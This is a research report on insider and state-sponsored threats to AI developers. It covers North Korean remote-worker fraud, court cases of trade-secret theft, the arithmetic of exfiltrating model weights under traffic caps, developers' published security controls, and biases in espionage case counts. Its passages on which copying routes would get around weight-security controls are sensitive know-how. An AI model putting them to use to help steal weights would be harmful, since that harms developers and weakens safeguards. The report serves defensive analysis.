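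In September 2026, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The announcement of the searches came on the same day as the Bostelle indictment, but *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department did not answer when asked whether the two were linked. The $3 million in the indictment may therefore be unrelated to the Texas laptop farms.

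### How firmly the cases point to a state

The convictions are for fraud, identity theft and money laundering, none of which requires a foreign government to be involved. The three Georgia men knew that the workers were overseas, but the Justice Department does not claim they knew the workers were North Korean. Kejia Wang, by contrast, travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme, and the people he met included a former classmate he knew to be from North Korea. Eight other defendants in Wang's case are still at large.

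Most of the evidence that the North Korean government directs the work comes from governments and security companies rather than from trials. It is still strong, because many of them reached the same conclusion from different records and the money is hard to explain otherwise. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites a US Treasury estimate that the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024. The American cases in the table total about $27 million over several years. If the Treasury estimate is roughly right, the prosecuted cases account for only a few per cent of the schemes' revenue.

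### What placed workers have taken

The Wang case is the most relevant to AI developers. Workers in that scheme gained access to their employers' source code. Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, one of them used a company laptop to open technical data without authorisation at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the stolen material was marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology.

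A worker placed under a false identity has stolen controlled technical data from a company working on AI. It is less clear whether anyone chose the company for its secrets. The Wangs did not plead guilty to stealing the data, and the Justice Department did not say who received it. The scheme involved more than 100 employers, so a few would have held sensitive files even if the workers had applied at random.

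Some signs point to deliberate targeting. Chapman's workers kept a collection of job advertisements from companies they particularly wanted to join. They also applied unsuccessfully to two federal agencies, which WYSU (2025) identifies as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that an unidentified federal agency later hired another worker remotely.

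Workers have also used stolen data for extortion, often after losing their jobs. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) summarises an FBI advisory that describes workers demanding payment, threatening former managers and sending paid helpers to intimidate companies in person. This pattern fits a scheme built on wages, because a worker has good reason to avoid suspicion while the salary lasts and can use stolen files to make money once it stops. A worker under orders to collect secrets might never send a demand.

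### AI companies among the targets

Prosecutors in these cases have not publicly identified any developer of frontier models as an employer. That is weak reassurance, because they name few employers. They did not name the Silicon Valley company in Chapman's case, for example, and it could be almost any company there.

The identity-software company Okta has published the most useful figures on interviews. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at about 5,000 companies. Interviews had risen markedly since mid-2023 at AI-focused organisations, which ranged from pure AI companies to businesses adding AI to existing products. Conant and Tilley judged that the workers were following the growth in vacancies rather than singling out AI. At most 10 per cent of candidates seemed to have reached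 a follow-up interview, though Conant and Tilley were less confident about that figure.

Amazon, which trains its own AI models, had blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get IT jobs there by December 2025. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, warned that the scheme was targeting AI and machine-learning jobs across the industry for their high salaries and access to valuable data. Amazon has not said how many North Korean applicants it hired before recognising them.

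Other firms have tried to count successes:

- CrowdStrike, a security company, found that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the year to August 2025, an increase of 220 per cent, according to Fortune (2025).
- Nisos, another security company, uncovered a cell of 22 people with 76 job offers between them. TechRadar reports that the investigation began when a suspected operative applied to Nisos itself to be a remote AI architect.
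- Recorded Future traced 22 invented personas that had applied to more than 1,100 companies, sending up to 60 applications a day (Salivio (2026), in *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs*). Some apparently led to jobs, ITPro adds.

All of these companies sell security services. Okta withholds details of its method to avoid warning the people it is watching, so outsiders cannot check the totals. But even a success rate of one in a hundred would be worthwhile for someone sending 60 applications a day.

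A fake job-application site impersonated Anthropic and other employers to trap job seekers, according to a CNN report in the AI Incident Database. Kell lists the site as an attempt to get hired at major AI companies, but it does not belong with the cases in this section because it was not a way to place a worker. It could still help attackers hack an AI developer through an existing employee, because people applying to one developer often work at another and may not want to tell their employer about a suspicious application.

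### Applicants who rely on AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic have written about such workers mainly as users of their models who sought or held jobs at other companies. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes banning ChatGPT accounts used to produce tailored résumés in bulk, complete coding assignments and answer interview questions in real time. The users seemed to be of two kinds. A core group built the tools, researched ways to feed altered video into a call, and drafted text for recruiting Americans to host laptops. Contractors, some apparently in Africa, filled in the applications and asked when they would be paid. OpenAI could not determine where the users were and did not claim to know whether anyone had been hired.

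Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) found that about 80 per cent of the Claude use it examined was consistent with the workers already having jobs. By subject, 61 per cent concerned front-end development, or work on the part of a program that users see, and only 10 per cent was interview preparation. Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude, yet were passing technical interviews and satisfying their employers.

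The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than its wording suggests. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do but not what they can do without it, and many competent engineers now give routine work to a model. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued with other governments, still describes many of the workers as highly skilled. Both may be right about different workers. If Anthropic is right, North Korea no longer has to train each worker for years before sending out applications. Models have become much better at programming since Anthropic's report appeared.

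The subjects in Anthropic's breakdown include building web pages, which is ordinary commercial work and very different from training large models. Nothing in the breakdown suggests that the workers had reached research posts.

### What changes for a research post in the office

Remote work lets several people share one job. One supplies the name, another may attend the interview, and a third writes the code. A research post in an AI developer's office requires one person to fill all these roles, because the person who was interviewed has to come in every day and discuss results with colleagues. Schmidt told Kell that it is "very, very hard to hide behind somebody else's identity" in an office.

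He also said that the impostors wrote markedly worse code in the office than remotely, which suggests that some of them had been hired and did come in, at least for a while. A single in-person interview is weaker protection than daily attendance, because the governments behind the FBI's alert have found that stand-ins now sometimes meet employers face to face.

References help if the employer finds the referee independently. Amazon has found fake companies with a real person who will confirm that an applicant used to work there, and Ding allegedly used a false referee too. A developer would be much harder to fool if it called a professor through the university's switchboard and asked about a paper the professor had written with the applicant. Publications take years to accumulate and come with co-authors and conference talks. An impostor could use a real researcher's name, but in a specialised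 field somebody would probably know what that researcher looks like.

A state that wanted to place a researcher would therefore need a real one, working under their own name. It could approach a doctoral student years before they apply for a job, or somebody who already had an offer. Identity checks would not catch them, because their degree, referees and papers would all be genuine. The North Korean cases are weak evidence of how often this could succeed. Ji Chaoqun, who joined the US Army reserve under his own name, is a closer parallel, though he was not a researcher at a technology company. This kind of placement is also slow, and the state could not quickly replace a failed candidate by sending out dozens more applications.

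But not everyone inside an AI developer is a researcher. The FBI (2025) describes contract IT work as a common way for North Koreans to get hired, and Conant and Tilley point out that staff at outsourcing firms are often embedded with several clients at once. An AI developer may never see the passport of a supplier's remote engineer. Such an engineer would normally have no access to model weights, but might be able to read internal documents or install something for a team of hackers. A state that already has thousands of people applying for remote jobs could try for one of those posts with almost no extra effort.

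## How material was copied and found, and what that means for model weights

Court files tend to be more informative about how insiders copied material than about how they were recruited, because copying leaves records and conversations often don't. The people in these cases took material out using cloud accounts, drives, phone cameras, printers, a notebook and their own memories. Most of these methods could be used to take a training recipe from an AI developer, but few could be used to take the weights of a large model.

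### Seven ways of copying

The last column of this table takes 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 gigabytes (GB), as the size of a large model.

| Method | Case | Quantity | Could it carry 2 TB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal cloud account | Linwei Ding, Google | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Yes, if the network lets that much out |
| Removable drive | Anthony Levandowski, Google (alleged in a civil suit) | One drive, attached for eight hours | Yes |
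| Photographs of a screen | Chen Li-ming and others, TSMC | About 400 to more than 700 photographs | No |
| Printing | A former SK hynix employee | About 4,000 pages | No |
| Employer's device in other hands | Christina Chapman's laptop farm | More than 90 laptops | Only if the device holds the weights or can reach them |
| Handwritten notes | Park, Samsung (prosecutors' account) | 12 pages | No |
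| Memory | CXMT's engineers (a defendant's account) | A recipe of 536 steps | No |

Levandowski's haul is the largest here with a published size. The Department of Justice's indictment alleged that he downloaded about 14,000 files around 11 December 2015, including circuit-board schematics for the laser sensors on Google's self-driving cars, and moved them to his own laptop three days later. The 9.7 GB usually quoted for Levandowski presumably refers to this download. His case is easy to confuse with Ding's, but Ding took about 14,000 pages, which is far less data.

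Waymo, the company that Google's self-driving project became, alleged in a civil suit that Levandowski had connected an external drive to his work laptop for eight hours and then wiped the laptop, according to The Washington Times (2019). Waymo settled the suit, so no court ruled on the allegation.

Reports differ on how many photographs the TSMC engineers took. PC Gamer's *TSMC employees allegedly shared 400 photos* puts the number at 400, while TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak* (2025) puts it above 700. The total probably matters less than what the photographs showed. According to TrendForce, TSMC said that twelve pages contained national core technology, the same number of pages that Park allegedly filled at Samsung.

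Twelve pages may not be enough to copy a chip process. Tom's Hardware, cited by PC Gamer, suggests that the pictures might make a poor blueprint because modern chip manufacturing is so complicated. CXMT took seven years to get from the notebook to volume production, which partly supports this.

None of the cases depends on a laptop that an employee kept after leaving. The closest are the North Korean laptop farm cases, where a laptop is useful to a thief mainly because of the systems it can connect to.

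### How the thefts came to light

The first sign of the theft is public, at least roughly, in eight of the cases.

| Case | First sign | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Outside tip about his pitch to investors | 19 months |
| Chen Li-ming and others, TSMC | Monitoring, according to TSMC | Up to about two years |
| Samaneh Ghandali, Google (alleged) | Monitoring | Unclear |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Staff found a recorder | About two days for that recorder; up to a month for other recordings |
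| Dejan Karabasevic, AMSC | The customer's own turbine | Three months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng, GE | FBI agents on another investigation noticed a talk he had given | Unclear |
| David Zheng, GE Aviation | FBI investigation of his trip | About six months |
| Park, Samsung (alleged) | A participant in a later scheme gave prosecutors a server | More than five years |

The Samsung entry is the least certain. Photographs of the recipe were on the server, but prosecutors may have had earlier leads.

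Monitoring raised the first suspicion in two of the eight cases, and one of those has not been tried in court. Eight cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but monitoring software often failed to identify what was being taken, even when it logged the transfer, as it did at Google.

None of the eight cases began with a border search, although several of the people involved travelled between the two countries. Colleagues noticed something in only one case, when they saw an object behind a television.

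As in Ding's case, logs were far more useful once somebody knew whom to investigate. Waymo could apparently tell how many hours a drive had been plugged in, which helps prosecutors but doesn't make the copied information secret again.

Some of these routes to discovery would probably fail if the stolen item were a set of weights. AMSC's technicians recognised their company's code because they had physical access to a turbine running it. A state that ran a stolen model on its own servers would not need to show it to anyone or pitch it to investors. The developer would have to detect the act of copying, preferably before it was complete.

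### The size of a model

A page of plain text takes about 3 kilobytes (KB), so Ding's 14,000 pages come to roughly 42 megabytes (MB). He also had 4,374 screenshots. Assuming half a megabyte for each, the total would be a little over 2 GB, which still fits on a cheap memory stick.

A model's weights are made up of individual numbers called parameters, and their total size depends on how many there are and how many bytes the developer uses to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte each and 2 TB at two bytes. Two terabytes is about 200 times the data Levandowski took and nearly 50,000 times the text Ding took.

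The figure of a trillion parameters is illustrative, but the resulting size is of the right order of magnitude. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights".

The next table compares sending material out over an unrestricted network connection with sending it under a cap of 1 GB a day. The unrestricted connection runs at 1 gigabit (0.125 GB) a second, which is ordinary for an office. The cap is only illustrative.

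| Material | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | Under a cap of 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pages of notes, typed up | 36 KB | Instant | Same day |
| Ding's pages, text only | 42 MB | A third of a second | Same day |
| Levandowski's files | 9.7 GB | 78 seconds | 10 days |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 35 days |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 500 days |
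| The same model, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 1,000 days |
| The same model, two bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 2,000 days |

A cap on outbound data would increase the time an insider needs to send out the largest of these models from an afternoon to five and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

The cap would not have stopped Ding. Even counting the screenshots, he copied an average of a few megabytes a day over about a year, far below any limit a company could work under. Catching someone like him depends on recognising what a file contains.

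### Where size protects weights and where it doesn't

Model weights are too large for most of the copying methods in the court files. Writing down a trillion parameters at one per second would take about 32,000 years. The same weights, at 2 TB, would fill some 670 million pages at 3 KB a page, so printing, photographing or memorizing them would not work. The remaining methods are cloud accounts, drives and machines that already have access to the weights.

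The value of model weights is also close to all-or-nothing. If Google had stopped Ding halfway, he would still have had about 7,000 pages, many of them useful on their own. Half a model's weights may be worth very little, so a developer that notices a transfer halfway through has probably prevented most of the loss. Slow transfer is therefore a defence even if the alarm is late, provided it goes off within those 2,000 days.

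Few employees need to open the weight files. Someone who wants to test a model can send it questions through an internal service instead. A developer can therefore let only a small fraction of its staff copy the weights while everyone else can still use the model. Documents that researchers have to read for their work are much harder to restrict this way.

But the size of the weights won't stop an insider who can attach storage to a machine that reads them, and neither will a limit on network traffic. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. Levandowski's drive was allegedly connected for eight hours, long enough to copy 3.6 TB at 1 gigabit a second, which is more than the largest model in the table. Copying the files he actually took would have needed less than two minutes at that speed.

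A very low cap is also hard to apply to machines that serve customers. Suppose a service generates a million tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per second. At about four bytes each, they would add up to around 350 GB of text a day, which the developer has to let out. The cap in the table is therefore realistic only for systems that store or train a model, and the serving systems need some other protection.

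Compression makes a model easier to steal. Developers can store each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality, and going from two bytes to half a byte cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Choosing a smaller model helps a thief even more. At half a byte each, 70 billion parameters take up 35 GB, less than four times what Levandowski downloaded, and could be copied out in five weeks under the illustrative cap. A thief might well settle for a developer's second-best model if it was much easier to take.

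### What AI developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail about its controls. It calls its stricter set of safeguards ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, described more than 100 security controls, including limits on traffic leaving the systems where weights are stored. As in the table above, unusual traffic reveals the theft, and security systems can then block it. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected that rates would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to finish copying a model unnoticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of the company's systems.

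The February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls. Five of them bear fairly directly on an insider who wants to copy weights:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights
- technical rules against writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter
- a requirement to use an approved, company-managed device to log in to systems that hold weights
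- central logging, with software that looks for anomalies

The other five are hardware security keys, hourly logins for privileged accounts, a list of permitted software, separation between networks, and refusal of requests from unapproved locations. They mainly hinder an outsider who has malware or a stolen password, rather than an insider who already has a key and works from an approved location.

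Of these measures, requiring a second employee's approval probably does the most to hinder recruitment. A state that had recruited one engineer would need to recruit another, or the first would have to give a colleague a believable reason for the request. Getting the colleague to agree may not always be hard, because people who approve each other's requests every day can come to do it as a courtesy, like scanning a colleague's badge at Google.

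Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop a recruited insider. The risk report puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3 and defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. It also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, including through "insider compromise". The standard therefore leaves out the people a state would most want to recruit to steal weights. The controls would still hinder them, but Anthropic says that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

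Until May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The broader exclusion took effect about a week before the company first applied the standard to a model.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, kept the same ten controls, according to a security blogger's reading of it (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted them and did not say which six. It also said that no frontier developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off easier ways to get a model's abilities, such as training a copy on the model's answers.

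Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes that case about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, among others. Whether Anthropic meets the standard depends largely on who counts as having access. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so people who do not work for Anthropic may be able to reach machines that process the weights. Very few of them would have permission to read the weights, but the public documents do not show how many could reach the machines.

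Less capable models get less protection. In February 2026 Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, but it makes less capable models, which are already easier to steal, even easier targets for a rival that just wants a decent model cheaply.

OpenAI describes similar controls more briefly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also lists controls on outgoing traffic and an insider-risk programme. Neither company publishes the rate at which its limits take effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether copying a model would take days or years.

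OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, when tests suggested that its model Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was strengthening protection and encryption for weights and restricting network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, so some work on one of its strongest models had evidently gone on under controls that OpenAI no longer considered good enough.

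All of this comes from the companies themselves. Their reports reasonably leave out details that would help an attacker, so outsiders have to take the strength of the controls largely on trust. The Ding indictment also lists impressive security measures at Google, yet it charges Ding with stealing the company's trade secrets.

### Isolated systems

A developer could go further and keep the weights on machines with no connection to outside networks. AMSC did this with its source code and still lost it through an employee who was allowed to use it. But isolating the weights would prevent theft over a network, so a thief would have to carry them out on physical media, which guards and locked rooms can make harder.

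Anthropic has been testing isolated networks. In May 2026 it was sceptical that they would be feasible within a year or two. By October, the latest version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had built prototype environments to find out how much productivity its staff would lose, and that it planned to run some models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not include matching physical security.

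The roadmap also describes a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Where a developer cannot cap customer traffic tightly, this check could help it confirm that the data going out was written by the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out a more demanding goal. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the fullest access could not use it to become much more capable of causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic presents this as a standard for the whole industry and says the company cannot commit to it alone.

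### Secrets that fit in a notebook

Limits on outgoing traffic do not protect algorithmic secrets, because these can fit in very small files. The twelve pages from Samsung, typed up, would use about 35 KB of a 1 GB daily allowance. The progress report that Levandowski admitted stealing was probably a tiny part of his 9.7 GB.

The main defence for this kind of secret is to let fewer people see it. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to restrict access by role to training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before a training run. It also planned regular sweeps of its offices for surveillance devices, which might find a recorder like the one at OpenAI, and decoy weights to expose anyone looking for the real ones. Researchers work faster when they can see which of their colleagues' experiments failed, so restricting what they know slows them down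 in a way that restricting access to weights does not.

Anthropic's other approach is closer monitoring. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI models to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Such a system might well have flagged Ding, who copied documents in bulk for a year. A researcher who only reads would be harder for it to detect. Looking up a colleague's experimental results is part of the job, and the log entry is the same whether or not the researcher later describes them to somebody else.

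## What case counts show and what they miss

A researcher who passes on secrets only in conversation will probably never appear in a count of cases. Several people have counted the cases that became public, and their totals range from 77 to about 900, mainly because they counted different things.

### Five collections

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists publicly reported Chinese espionage against the United States. Nicholas Eftimiades, the former official who criticised Google's security in Ding's case, keeps a larger database of Chinese espionage cases. *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (Cooper, 2025) reported that it held 855 cases, and a podcast episode, *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases*, gives a figure of about 900.

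For *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, Kim (2021) searched the federal courts' online records for everyone charged under the 1996 Act. Kim, a lawyer, worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. The magazine MIT Technology Review built a database of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. The oldest cases are in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre.

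| Collection | Period | What gets a case in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Since 2000 | Public reports of Chinese espionage in the US, including hacking but not smuggling or civil suits | 224 incidents |
| Eftimiades | Total as of 2025 | Cases he classes as Chinese espionage | 855, later about 900 |
| Kim | 1996–2020 | A charge under the Economic Espionage Act, whoever was to benefit | 276 defendants in 190 cases |
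| MIT Technology Review | 2018–2021 | The Justice Department had listed or acknowledged the case as part of the China Initiative | 77 cases |
| Herbig | 1947–2015 | Americans convicted of espionage or a related crime, or against whom there was clear evidence | 209 people |

The five collections all leave out the strongest American case of a state recruiting inside a Silicon Valley company, that of Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee whom a jury found to be a Saudi agent. Three of the collections cover only China, Kim's covers only one statute, and Herbig's report came out two years before prosecutors charged Abouammo.

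### How often a state is involved

CSIS says its survey focuses on Chinese intelligence officers and their agents, along with covert influence operations. Hacking accounts for 46 per cent of the incidents. Of the incidents where CSIS could identify who was responsible, 49 per cent directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41 per cent private Chinese citizens, and 10 per cent other people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited.

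Ten per cent of the 224 incidents is about 22 in more than two decades, and some of the people involved worked for the government. The list includes a few company insiders with a clear link to a state body. Prosecutors determined that Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. Yu Long left an American employer with trade secrets after a state-run institute in Shenyang recruited him in 2014.

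Other entries have a much weaker link to state operations. One concerns a technical director at the paint maker Valspar who downloaded its secrets before taking a job in Shanghai with Nippon Paint, a company founded in Japan. The list also includes Pangang's attempted theft of DuPont's secrets as fact, although prosecutors dropped that charge in 2026. So the 224 incidents are a poor count of state operations but a useful index of cases to look up.

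The percentages also depend on who sorted the cases. An earlier version, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), listed 152 incidents, and private citizens made up 30 per cent of the actors, compared with 41 per cent in the later version. The added incidents may have involved a larger share of private citizens, or the compilers may have changed how they classified people. CSIS says the list is probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". It adds that the rise after 2009 could reflect more spying, more reporting, or a government more willing to blame China in public.

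Kim's figures are more reliable because they start from court files. Of the 276 defendants, only 31 faced a charge of economic espionage, the offence that involves a foreign state. The other 89 per cent faced only charges of trade secret theft. The alleged beneficiary was a person or company in China for 46 per cent of defendants and in the United States for 42 per cent, as American firms hired from one another.

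The Department of Justice (2021) gave higher figures on its China Initiative page. It said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had "at least some nexus to China". The first figure describes a small class of cases, with only 31 defendants in 24 years by Kim's count. A case can also have a "nexus" to China without an intended beneficiary there, which probably explains part of the gap between 60 and 46 per cent.

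But a count based on one statute misses many cases. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that prosecutors pursuing suspected technology theft have often charged other offenses. Herbig found the same in spying cases. Twice as many people had been charged with acting as a foreign government's agent since 2001 as in any earlier decade, perhaps because the espionage statutes require stricter proof of intent.

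### Volunteers and recruits

Herbig's study has the best figures on who makes the first approach, because it records whether spies volunteered or were recruited. Most of the 209 spies in the study passed government secrets, so they are an imperfect guide to employees of AI developers. The most relevant are the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, and the study records who made the first approach for 66 of them.

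| How they began, 1990–2015 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 39 | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 16 | 24% |
| Recruited by a friend | 8 | 12% |
| Recruited by a family member | 3 | 5% |

A foreign service recruited about one in four. The true share is probably higher, because volunteers are easier to catch. Thirteen people in this group made their first contact through a foreign embassy, and the FBI is widely known to watch the entrances of embassies likely to buy secrets. A professional can teach a recruit how to avoid attention. If volunteers were twice as likely to be caught as recruits (an invented ratio), the 39 volunteers and 27 recruits would imply that only 42 per cent of everyone in the two groups, caught or not, had volunteered.

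A recruiter who seems to be a friend may also be working for an intelligence service. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman with a handler in China, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Bergersen hoped for a well-paid consulting job when he retired, and Kuo claimed to be setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan. Kuo also paid for trips to Las Vegas and let Bergersen believe that the information he provided was going to Taiwan. An AI researcher courted by a start-up could be just as mistaken about who was behind it.

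Herbig classified motives in two ways, and the next table gives both for the 67 people who began since 1990. The second column includes minor motives, so one person can appear in several rows.

| Motive | Sole or main motive | Any part of the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation (a wish to please somebody) | 7 | 22 |
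| Recognition | 1 | 18 |
| Thrills | 0 | 5 |
| Coercion | 0 | 2 |

In Herbig's summary, money makes up 28 per cent of motives, which sounds low because the 67 people had 134 motives between them. Money was the main motive for 37 per cent of the people and played some part for 55 per cent. These figures are judgements based on published accounts, and spies who have been caught tend to make their reasons sound better than they were.

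Few people got rich, and 34 of the 50 whose payments are known received nothing, although many of those 34 were caught before they could deliver. The mixture of money, resentment and recognition as motives fits Dejan Karabasevic at AMSC quite well.

The low figure for coercion, two in 67, may not apply to the many foreign nationals who work at AI developers. Herbig studied only American citizens, and CSIS argues that Chinese nationals with close family in China are more exposed to pressure.

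### From a theft to a published case

Before an insider's theft can enter any of these collections, it usually has to pass three filters.

Cases drop out at each stage between a theft and a prosecution. The company first has to detect the theft, and Google took nineteen months to notice what Ding had copied. The company then has to decide whether to tell the authorities. Reporting a theft can alarm customers and investors, tie up engineers as witnesses, and give defence lawyers a reason to argue in public that the company's security was poor. Dismissing the employee quietly causes much less trouble. If the company does report the theft, prosecutors may still decide not to charge because they lack proof of intent, the suspect has left the country, or the best evidence comes from a secret source. The order of these stages can vary. FBI agents, for example, noticed Xiaoqing Zheng before GE did.

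If each of the three filters lets through a fixed share, the number of thefts is the number of published cases divided by the product of the three shares. The table starts from forty published cases.

| Detected | Reported | Charged | Share of thefts published | Thefts implied by 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.2% | 78 |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% | 533 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 1,600 |

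These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The same forty cases could result from fewer than a hundred thefts or well over a thousand, depending mostly on the detection rate, which is the hardest rate to estimate.

Two official figures from early 2020 are a poor guide to how often FBI investigations lead to charges. Lewis's *Criminalizing China* records that the FBI's director said in February 2020 that the bureau had about a thousand investigations into attempted Chinese theft of American technology. A month later the Justice Department published 39 examples of China-related cases since April 2018. The second figure is about 4 per cent of the first, but the 39 cases were only examples, several investigations can concern one scheme, and some suspects turn out to have done nothing.

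The filters also change the mix of published cases. Suppose employees started 80 of 100 thefts themselves and a state service recruited the insider in the other 20. If 30 per cent of the self-started thefts became public but only 5 per cent of the state-recruited ones, there would be 24 published cases of self-started theft and one of state recruitment. State recruitment would then make up 4 per cent of published cases, when the true figure was 20 per cent. These rates are invented too, but it is plausible that state-recruited thefts become public less often, because an intelligence service would try to keep its source from attracting the kind of attention Ding did.

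A list of cases built from announcements also leaves out those that were never publicized. Kim found that the Justice Department had issued press releases for 80 per cent of defendants with Asian names and 51 per cent of those with Western names. The sample had 137 defendants with Western names and 129 with Asian names. Western names therefore made up about 52 per cent of the two groups, but they would make up only about 40 per cent of a list drawn solely from press releases.

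### Cases that collapsed

The filter arithmetic assumes that every published case was a real theft, but some were not. In 1999, for example, prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with stealing nuclear documents for China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling data (ASEE Prism, 2022). A federal judge apologised to him, and he won $1.6 million from the government and news organisations.

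In May 2015, FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. Prosecutors accused him of sending Chinese colleagues the design of an American company's pocket heater, a device used to make superconducting films. Other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device, and prosecutors dropped the charges that September. The investigators had apparently not understood the technology. The same mistake could easily happen with AI, because published and secret methods can look very similar to an outsider.

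Two later failures were part of the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. MIT Technology Review reported that from 2019 the initiative largely targeted academic researchers.

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial on charges that he hid his work for a Beijing university from NASA, which funded some of his research. The jury could not agree in June 2021, and the judge acquitted him of every count that September. *It Won't Take Long Until It's My Turn* (Tong, 2025) describes how Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was arrested at home in front of his wife and daughter in January 2021. Prosecutors said he had failed to disclose Chinese connections in grant applications. A year later they dropped the case, admitting they could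 no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

Neither Hu nor Chen was charged with stealing a secret, so their cases are better evidence that the initiative had drifted from its purpose than that trade-secret prosecutions are unreliable. Only 3 per cent of Kim's cases involved academic or government research institutions, where there is less to steal because researchers want to publish.

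MIT Technology Review's reporters had to work out for themselves which cases the initiative included. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021) recounts how they started from press releases, located the matching court files, and found that the two sometimes differed. They also added cases that officials had acknowledged but not listed, including Chen's. Only 19 of the 77 cases in the database included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by December 2021, but many others were abroad or awaiting trial, so the rest should not be read as failures.

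Kim's study is a better guide to how often trade-secret charges fail. Prosecutors won convictions for trade-secret theft against 70 per cent of defendants and for fraud or another serious crime against 11 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent or so were acquitted, had all charges dropped, or pleaded guilty only to a lesser offence such as making a false statement. If 18 per cent of the forty cases in the filter example involved no theft, the estimates would fall from 78 to 64 and from 533 to 437. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about detection, but the people in that 18 per cent may have been arrested for something they did not do.

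### Unequal treatment

The risk of a failed charge varied among defendants. Kim used defendants' names to compare ethnic groups, since court records do not usually include ethnicity.

| | Western names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Never convicted, or only of a false statement or similar offence | 11% | 25% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 62% | 22% |
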